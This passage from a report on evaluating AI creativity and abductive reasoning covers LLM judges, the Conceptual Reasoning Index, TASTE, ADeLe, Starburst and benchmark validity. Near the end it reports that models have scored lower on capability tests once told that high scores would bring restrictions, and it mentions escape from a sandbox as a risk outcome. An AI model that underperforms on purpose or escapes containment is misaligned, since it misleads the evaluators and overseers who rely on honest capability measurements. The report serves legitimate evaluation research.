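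Each model then judged all the answers, including its own. The models' rankings correlated with one another at 0.77 to 0.87 on average, and no model favoured its own answers. This fits the results on elaboration, because the prompts asked for five-word answers, which leave almost no room for the detail that a judge might otherwise reward.

The study gives much weaker evidence that the judges were right. Al Rabeyah and colleagues checked the judgements against the type of prompt behind each answer, assuming that the forceful prompts had produced the most creative answers. No person rated these answers. The judges' instructions also defined creativity in the same words as the forceful prompts, so the judges were partly recognising answers written to their own definition. No surgeon would try one of the supposedly most creative uses for a cotton swab, "constructing makeshift micro-surgical sutures".

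The researchers also averaged the scores of five answers at a time before comparing the rankings, so errors on single answers could cancel out. A judge could therefore rank the three types of prompt perfectly and still often choose the worse of two good ideas.

Agreement among judges is good evidence that their scores are accurate only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose nine models each add half a point to any detailed answer and also make random errors of about 0.6 points. Averaging their scores cuts the random error to 0.2 points (0.6/√9) but leaves the extra half point, so the models would agree closely while all scoring detailed answers too high. The shoe and fork data look a little like this, since the three machines' average scores correlated with one another at 0.61 to 0.77, while OCSAI's correlated with people's at 0.28.

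Models may share preferences because they learn from similar text. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models the goal and results of recent machine-learning papers and asked which of two directions to pursue next. Across 80 pairs of directions, the models shared some preferences that the papers' authors did not. Trehan and Chopra don't assume the authors were right, and the models' agreement can't show who was right.

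### Rating arguments when nobody can check the conclusion

A tester could check an answer to the fork question by trying the suggested use. Some questions in philosophy and AI safety have no practical test, so human judgement is the only available standard. *GEAR* could do without reference answers because software can run its hypotheses, but arguments about ethics can't be checked that way.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, respond by asking models to judge arguments instead of conclusions. The index, which researchers at Redwood Research and Anthropic developed together, combines three tests:

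| Test | Weight | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rates arguments against a stated position |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Gives probabilities and preferences that should be logically consistent |
| DTBench | 20% | Answers 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory |

ACCoRD checks whether a model's probability estimates are consistent, so it needs no expert to supply the correct ones. It might ask a model how likely event A is, and ask another copy of the same model how likely A and B are together. The second figure should not be higher, just as adding a forgetful new driver to the cleaning-lorry story can't make it more probable. If the second figure is higher, at least one of the estimates must be wrong, though passing the check doesn't show that either is right.

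LMCA is closer to scoring open answers. It has 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts, with expert ratings based on a detailed rubric. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a model's score partly reflects how well it predicts one person's judgement. As a check, four to six people independently rated about 50 arguments, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. People who rated the same arguments agreed with each other more than they agreed with models.

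Because human ratings contain some noise, Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85 out of 100 on LMCA. If that judge had perfect marks on the other two tests, its index score would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91, which is the ceiling for the index. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6, on a scale where 0 corresponds to guessing. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expect models to approach the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

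The overall index may overstate how well models judge answers, because the decision-theory questions have become easy. Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of them right. If Opus 5 had earned full marks on them, its weighted average on the other two tests would be 67.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) sets a task on which models do much worse. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. One set of proposals answers a question from someone whose defences keep passing their tests while new kinds of attack get through. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5.

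At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal, others who had read the same pair shared that preference only 53% of the time. The team had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores, then kept only the judgements in which they reported strong confidence. This raised agreement to 68%, and requiring a gap of at least two points between the proposals' scores raised it further. The final test has 92 pairs, with an estimated human accuracy of 77%.

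To make that estimate, the team drew each proposal's score at random from researchers who had not discussed it with the person whose preference set the answer, because for many pairs no second researcher had scored both proposals. Agreement was 83% where one other researcher had scored both, but there were only 50 such pairs.

Fable 5 scored highest of the models in the standard test, at 60%. The other models scored between about 41% and 59%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with only 92 pairs. The gap between 60% and 77% applies only to proposals on which a confident expert saw a clear difference. On ordinary pairs, people agree too little for anyone to tell whether a model judged them well.

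Fable 5 did worse when both proposals answered the same question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, fewer than the 9 expected from guessing. On those 18 pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

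A reader commenting on *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to think. The researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for 15 proposals, an average of 10 minutes each. Fable 5 wrote little before answering and couldn't search the web. Its scores give the objection some support, since it scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. But more effort did not help the other models as reliably.

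Models that do well on other tests can still do poorly on TASTE. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance on it, though they are among the strongest models on general tests of agents and Opus 5 led the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

The test's answers are experts' preferences, not experimental results, so a low score doesn't show that a model would choose research that fails. Experts also disagree. In the recorded discussions, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about how the world works, such as whether a technique would generalise, and 21% came from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty.

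### What improves a machine's marks

Trimming answers to the core idea has the most direct evidence and suits tests that measure only originality. It works poorly for the dough question, because "use the wine bottle" leaves out the steps that show whether the plan would work. For such questions, testers could ask everyone for answers of the same length, such as two sentences with one reserved for the method. This limits the extra detail a model can add but leaves room to explain how the idea works.

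Scoring instructions have helped some judges. On TASTE, Fable 5 scored 46% without the researchers' instructions and 60% with them, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 46% to 48%. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences raised GPT-5.6 Sol to 54% but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. With so few pairs, some of these changes may be due to chance. Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that the models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, rather than what makes a proposal good.

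Scored examples seem to work better when they answer the same question as the response being scored. Cooper and colleagues had one model write a new argument against a position and another model rate it. The second model was first given the rubric and three rated arguments against the same position, and its ratings were fairly accurate. A tester could do the same for the wet street question by giving the judge three marked answers, one each about rain, a lorry and a film crew.

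Comparing answers directly, instead of scoring each one separately, improves models' judgments less clearly than people's. Al Rabeyah and colleagues' judges matched the expected order better when they scored the answers than when they ranked them. On TASTE, Fable 5 did about as well when it scored proposals one at a time (58%) as when it saw them in pairs. Comparisons also add a source of error, because swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Testers can reduce this error by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results.

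Using several judges can help if they make different mistakes. In their 2023 data, Sun, Gu and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT labelled too many answers creative, while their trained model tended to label too few. They suggested combining the two by a weighted vote but did not test it. Combining three models that all give higher scores to long answers would help little, so a tester should check what errors the judges make before adding more of them.

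Only a comparison with human scores can reveal a bias that all the judges share. The sample for this comparison should include answers from the kind of system under test, since OCSAI looked twice as accurate on students' answers as on the full collection. It also needs enough good answers, and a random sample of 200 from the shoe and fork data would contain, on average, fewer than one that the human raters had scored 4 or more. Testers can instead pick extra answers from the top of each judge's ranking and have people score them without knowing the machine's marks. They can also add some long, well-written answers that would never work, to see how the machine marks them.

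## What short-question scores say about longer tasks and real behaviour

Even if a tester could measure exactly how original a model's uses for a fork are, the score would matter to someone assessing risk only if it predicted something else, such as whether the model could finish a long job after its usual tools failed. The evidence on whether it does is mostly indirect, and comes from longer tests of similar skills and from statistical studies of how scores on different tests relate to one another.

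### Why the UK institute added longer tasks

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute use short questions heavily but came to doubt that they could show whether a model would be useful to a scientist. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, in *Long-Form Tasks*, argue that such questions mainly test knowledge, while guiding someone through an experiment also takes planning and reasoning. The best evidence would come from a human uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with a model's help and another with only the internet. These studies are slow and expensive, so the institute wanted a method between short questions and a full uplift study.

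In a long-form task, the model writes full instructions for reaching a scientific goal. A good answer would take an expert several hours to write and is about ten times as long as a good answer to one of the institute's short questions. In one task, the goal is to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the modification spread to other plants. Each plan gets a rubric score from 0 to 10 for how likely it is to work, and any plan below 5 lacks something essential.

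A plan earns points in a fixed order and stops earning them at the first requirement it misses. Two plans that lack the same component might both score 2, even if adding it would raise one to 3 and the other to 8. The institute therefore also gives partial credit for everything useful in a plan. A test of improvisation could use both scores, one for whether the plan would work and one for how close it came.

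Among models from late 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview did best on the petunia task, and a model judge rated 86% of its plans feasible. But when experts checked a small sample of the plans the judge had passed, they downgraded more than 70% of them. Many of these plans used a generic version of a component that the rubric required them to name, and the judge was more lenient about this than the experts. Longer answers cover more of the real task, but a judge can also miss more errors in them.

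Pencharz and colleagues point out that writing a plan involves no trial and error, a limitation that short questions share. A scientist in a laboratory, by contrast, spends much of the time working out why something failed. The researchers don't know whether their scores predict success in the laboratory.

### What feedback and persistence add

A single answer contains a system's first idea but no evidence of how the system would react if the idea failed. In a long job, that reaction can matter more than the quality of the first idea. Imagine two systems that each have to complete 20 steps, all of which must succeed:

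| System | Steps right first time | Jobs finished without repairs | Mistakes noticed and repaired | Jobs finished with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 36% | 50% | 60% |
| B | 90% | 12% | 80% | 67% |

Suppose system A gets 95% of steps right and system B gets 90%, so a short test puts A five points ahead. If neither system repairs its mistakes, A is about three times as likely as B to complete a 20-step task (0.95^20 ≈ 36% against 0.90^20 ≈ 12%). But if B is better at catching its own mistakes, it can finish more tasks than A despite scoring lower on the short test.

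*Numberwang*, a small pilot experiment from December 2024, tested how models respond to feedback. The experimenters adapted a task by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people try to discover a hidden rule about lists of numbers. Each model saw three lists that followed the rule. It could then propose five new lists per round, for up to 19 rounds, and learn which ones followed the rule.

Suppose the rule is that the numbers must increase, and the first list is 2, 4, 6. A solver who suspects "even numbers going up by two" would get a yes for 10, 12, 14 and every similar list. Testing 1, 5, 100 is more useful because it breaks the suspected rule, so a yes would show that the suspected rule is too narrow.

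The 11 models found 11% of the ten rules on average. A version of Claude Sonnet found the most, with four rules, while four models found none. The experimenters repeatedly told the models to try to refute their own hypotheses, but the models did not do so consistently. Some added exceptions to a failed rule instead of dropping it. This matters for the wet-street question, where an answer can earn full marks by naming a check that would separate two explanations. A model that can name such a check may still not carry it out, or may not revise its explanation afterwards.

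People also find it hard to gather their own evidence. Only about 20% of Wason's participants solved the version with increasing numbers, although he had deliberately given them a misleading example. Newer models have struggled with this too, as in AbductionBench's interactive tasks.

Escape rooms test persistence and resourcefulness together. *EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2025) put models in simulated escape rooms, where they had to work out the goals and use tools in unconventional ways. Without hints, the models made only 15% progress on average. Those models are now badly out of date, so the figure doesn't indicate how well current ones would do.

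The researchers' attempt to improve the result is more useful today. They built a program called EscapeAgent, which added one routine for thinking up innovative uses for tools and another for keeping track of unsolved tasks. It finished games with up to 40% fewer steps and hints. Like the first routine, the fork question prompts the model to think of unusual uses, but it also names the object. An escape room doesn't identify which object to consider, so a model might do well on the short question and still overlook the object it needs.

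### Inferring the physics of an invented universe

Starburst, the game that Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault use as a reasoning test, is closer to the street question. The player infers the laws of a fictional universe from observations of its sky. The player gets better instruments over the game's 20 eras and tries to find the laws in as early an era as possible.

From era 10 onwards, the player has a complete map on which every object keeps the same label. Before that, the player mostly gets lists of the angles at which unlabelled objects appeared, and has to infer which sightings belong to the same object before looking for a law. This takes a long chain of abductive inferences, each depending on the ones before it.

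| Solver | Earliest era in which it solved the game |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 18 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 17 |
| o1 (occasionally) | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 15 or earlier |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (by April 2026) | 10 |
| Two human players | 6 and 5 |

Era 15 matters because a solver there must discover a law of interaction that models are unlikely to have read about. In February 2025, the game's creator suspected that the next generation of models would not reach it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it within two months. In April 2026, he guessed that the step from era 10 to era 9 would hold models back for a year or two. The scores in the table predate Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so models may already have made that step.

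To test whether the game's length was the problem, Starburst's makers built two similar games, one that takes a person about two hours and one that takes about four. Gemini 3.1 Pro mastered the shorter game but not the longer one. But length doesn't fully explain the results, because some models that could complete much longer tasks on METR's tests, which are mostly coding, mastered neither game. Those models' success at long coding tasks did not carry over to a four-hour puzzle, so there is little reason to assume that success at a one-minute question carries over to a week of work.

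The testers also changed the game as models improved. At first they gave a model the data from one era and asked for an answer. Since early 2026 they have given it five turns of data at a time and let it choose between answering and asking for more. The model must now judge whether the evidence is good enough to stop, which the street question does not require. In a chemistry version, the player mixes substances and watches the reactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well in this version but did not master it. The makers take this as a sign that models still have trouble with acting over long periods, rather than with choosing experiments as such.

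### Predicting success from a task's demands

The most developed method for predicting performance on unseen tasks is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe it in a preprint. The journal Nature published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The method has four steps:

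1. GPT-4o reads each test question and rates how much the question demands on 18 scales, from 0 to 5. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover kinds of knowledge. The other two record how unusual the question is and how much time it takes.
2. The researchers give the model under test 16,108 of these rated questions, drawn from 20 existing benchmarks.
3. For each scale, they plot how often the model succeeds at each level of demand, using only questions that demand no more of anything else. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
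4. They train a small statistical program, called an assessor, to predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly. It uses the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

Suppose a model has an ability of 4.5 for everyday knowledge and 2.5 for spatial reasoning. It will probably fail a packing puzzle that demands level 1 everyday knowledge and level 4 spatial reasoning, and the ratings show that weak spatial reasoning is the likely reason.

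An ability measured this way is more stable than an average score. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of one set of science questions correctly, and its measured ability was 4.3. If the testers had repeated the hardest questions 500 times, its average score would have dropped below 40%, but its measured ability would still have been 4.3. Average scores on two sets of fork questions can also differ just because one set has harder objects.

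The researchers measured how well the assessor separates successes from failures. Take one question that the model answered correctly and one that it got wrong. The measure, called AUROC, is the chance that the assessor gave the first a higher probability of success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Averaged over 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones, the results were as follows:

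| What the assessor had to predict | ADeLe | A language model trained to predict success |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from tasks it had not seen | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from benchmarks it had not seen | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The last row is the most relevant to whether short questions predict long tasks, because the tasks the assessor had to predict differed most from those it learned from. ADeLe still did much better than guessing there, but it did less well for models that reason at length before answering, as most leading models now do. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o.

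Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. The preprint's 0.88 for GPT-4o is an AUROC, and it applies to familiar tasks. The 88% therefore probably doesn't mean that 88 out of 100 predictions about unfamiliar tasks are correct.

### Whether ADeLe covers resourcefulness or abduction

None of the 18 scales is named after resourcefulness or abductive reasoning. The closest is "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction", which includes forming hypotheses. A level 2 example describes a garden on a fictional planet where pale yellow and pale orange plants grow towards the light but dark blue and dark red ones don't. The solver has to form a simple hypothesis about how colour relates to behaviour. An example at the top level involves studying synthesisers, amplifiers and effects pedals and recombining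 their principles into a new instrument, which is nearer to resourcefulness.

A single rating on this scale therefore mixes parts of both abilities with learning and analogy. The scale also overlaps heavily with others, as the only two pairs of scales with a correlation above 0.8 both included it.

The dough question would draw on several scales, including everyday knowledge and spatio-physical reasoning, which covers how objects interact. Perhaps some of these ratings together would predict who can improvise a rolling pin. ADeLe's results can't show whether they would, because Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with more than one valid answer, which are hard to mark automatically. That rule excludes the fork question, the street question and most problems that call for improvisation. *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists the 63 tasks, which include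 law school admission questions, competition mathematics and medical calculations. Most of the benchmarks require no spatio-physical reasoning.

*Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of the study's co-authors, says that scales for planning and execution are still to come, as are scales for propensities such as deception. In the meantime, researchers could rate the MacGyver problems on the existing 18 scales. Human graders have already marked hundreds of answers to those problems as feasible or not, so it would be fairly easy to test whether general abilities predict improvisation.

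### Scores that rise together for other reasons

Even if somebody found that models with good fork scores also escape from more rooms, the correlation could have several causes, and most benchmarks provide little help in telling them apart. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Slightly more than half of the papers gave some evidence that their test was valid. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

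Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This is a serious omission for small sets of questions. If one model passes 60 of 100 improvisation problems and another passes 50, the ten-point lead could easily be luck, because chance alone typically shifts the difference by about seven points.

Bean and colleagues also criticise testing models with whatever questions are at hand. In their example, a mathematics exam taken without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. Similarly, psychologists chose forks and bricks because everyone knows them. A model that improvises well with kitchen equipment may do much worse with a damaged database or an unfamiliar laboratory instrument.

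Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked which tests rank models similarly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, of which 48 gave usable results. Two reasoning tests should agree with each other more than either does with a knowledge test, but often they didn't, which suggests that the tests were not measuring reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities.

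Desai and colleagues examined benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and separated those that used a model judge from the rest. After this separation, shared scoring strongly predicted whether two benchmarks agreed, and a shared concept no longer helped predict it. Scores on the fork and street questions might therefore rise together because the same judge gives higher scores to fluent answers in both, even if resourcefulness and abduction are unrelated. The study left out tests that need human scoring or have more than one turn, so it provides no direct evidence about human-rated fork answers or escape rooms.

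A single test can also measure something other than what its name suggests. BBQ, a popular benchmark for social bias, has questions like this one: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ's accuracy score matched their rankings on reasoning tests better than their rankings on other bias tests. Researchers could run the same check on the fork question by testing whether its scores correlate more strongly with escape-room results than with vocabulary scores.

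Model size is another possible cause. Large models may do better at both fork questions and escape rooms because they do better at nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the usual statistical methods handle this badly. Some methods, borrowed from psychology, infer hidden abilities from a set of scores but ignore model size, so the main "ability" they identify is often just model size. Others use size to predict scores but ignore measurement error.

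Kearns combines them in a model where size influences a system's abilities, and the abilities influence its scores, with some allowance for error. When Kearns fitted the model to results from a public leaderboard, it predicted scores on tasks not used in the fitting better than the size-based method did. The approach would suit a study of resourcefulness well, but companies such as OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so researchers could apply it more easily to open ones.

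### Famous questions and weak prompts

Even a strong correlation could come from memorization. Duncker's candle problem appears in many psychology textbooks, usually with its solution, so a model that correctly suggests pinning the box to the wall may only have memorized the answer. In the Numberwang pilot, one supposedly difficult rule was easier than expected, possibly because it was a variation on a well-known number sequence.

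A tester can reduce this problem by changing a detail so that the famous answer fails. If the tacks come in a glass jar instead of a cardboard box, nobody can pin the container to the wall. A model that still recommends pinning it is relying on memory. If it instead suggests melting some wax to fix the candle in a safer place, it has at least taken the change into account. ADeLe's rating for how unusual a question is could also help show whether a model's success depends on familiar questions. Testers can also keep material secret, as Starburst's creator did by removing details of the game's laws from a public post to keep them out of training data.

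A low score may mean only that the prompt was poor. The Numberwang experimenters spent about seven hours improving their prompt, but they gave the models no worked examples or extra tools and ran only one conversation per model for each rule. In about a quarter of cases, mostly with smaller models, the reply was not in the required computer-readable format, so a model could have found the rule and still failed.

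Desai and colleagues found the same problem when they compared their rankings of three models with earlier results. On ten benchmarks, the two sets of rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others, where models had to write an answer that a computer checked for an exact match, the correlation was only 0.25. Both studies used the same questions and models, and the difference probably arose because the earlier researchers had included examples in their prompts. An open question with no required format avoids this problem, but a vague prompt can still leave it unclear whether the tester wants strange ideas or practical ones.

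### Which people the models are compared with

Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault object that most benchmarks report either a single figure for "human performance" or none. Given only the average, readers can't tell whether a model that scores 20% above it is level with the 60th percentile of people or ahead of every genius.

Their main example is ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which a human panel officially scored 100%. That figure means at least two people solved each puzzle within two tries. The average participant solved 66% of the puzzles they attempted, and looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as attempting it. Participants earned money for correct answers and could skip puzzles without penalty, so they had good reason to avoid the ones that looked hard.

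The choice of human baseline matters as much for improvisation. On the MacGyver problems, a randomly chosen person scored about 65%, while the best of several people scored nearly 99%. A model that scored 80% would therefore be well above the average person but well below the best of a group.

Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault want benchmark makers to publish the full distribution of human scores where they can. Failing that, they ask for results from at least two people or groups at different points in the distribution, an honest estimate of where those people stand, and conditions as similar as possible for people and models. This is hard to do for Starburst, because a game takes a person roughly 5 to 50 hours, and its makers admit they have very little human data. Short questions make it easier, since a researcher can collect hundreds of human answers to a question about a fork in an afternoon.

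ADeLe takes a different approach to the same goal. Its levels follow a rule of thumb that about one person in ten could answer a level 2 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. One of its co-authors lists better calibration against human populations among the work still to do.

### Describing an action and taking it

Answers to short questions about what a system would do are weak evidence of what it does. A model asked how it would respond to losing access to a file it needs will probably write that it would contact the file's owner. The same model, working as an agent six hours into a job, might see the lost access only as an error message among thousands of lines of output, with nobody telling it that a choice about permission has come up. It can also run any command, and each command changes what it sees next. Because the two situations differ this much, there is no strong reason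 to expect the same behaviour in both.

This objection has less force against questions about ability. If a model cannot think of anything to do with a wine bottle when asked directly, it is unlikely to think of something during a long task. But a model that answers well when asked may still not think of such uses during a long task, so a well-elicited score on the fork question is more useful as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

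Even that limit depends on the model's effort, which may vary with the stated purpose of a task. Bengio and colleagues report that models have scored lower on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. A model might also put less effort into work that seems ethically doubtful.

A question that merely mentions danger may not have either effect, but the possibility is a good reason to leave risk out of a capability test's wording. "List ways to use these tools" and "List ways an AI could use these tools to escape" may produce different levels of effort as well as different answers. A tester who needs the second wording can give the model the same problem both ways and compare the scores. If the model scores lower on the version that mentions risk, the tester should not attribute the gap to a lack of ability.

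None of these studies links a score on the fork, dough or street question to a measured risk outcome, such as success at copying itself out of a sandbox or breaking into a network. The proposal to map combinations of abilities to risks would need such data. Researchers could give several dozen models a fresh set of short questions, along with simplified versions of dangerous tasks in a sealed environment. They would then have to check whether the short scores improve predictions based on each model's size and ordinary benchmark results, since otherwise the questions would add nothing to a risk assessment.
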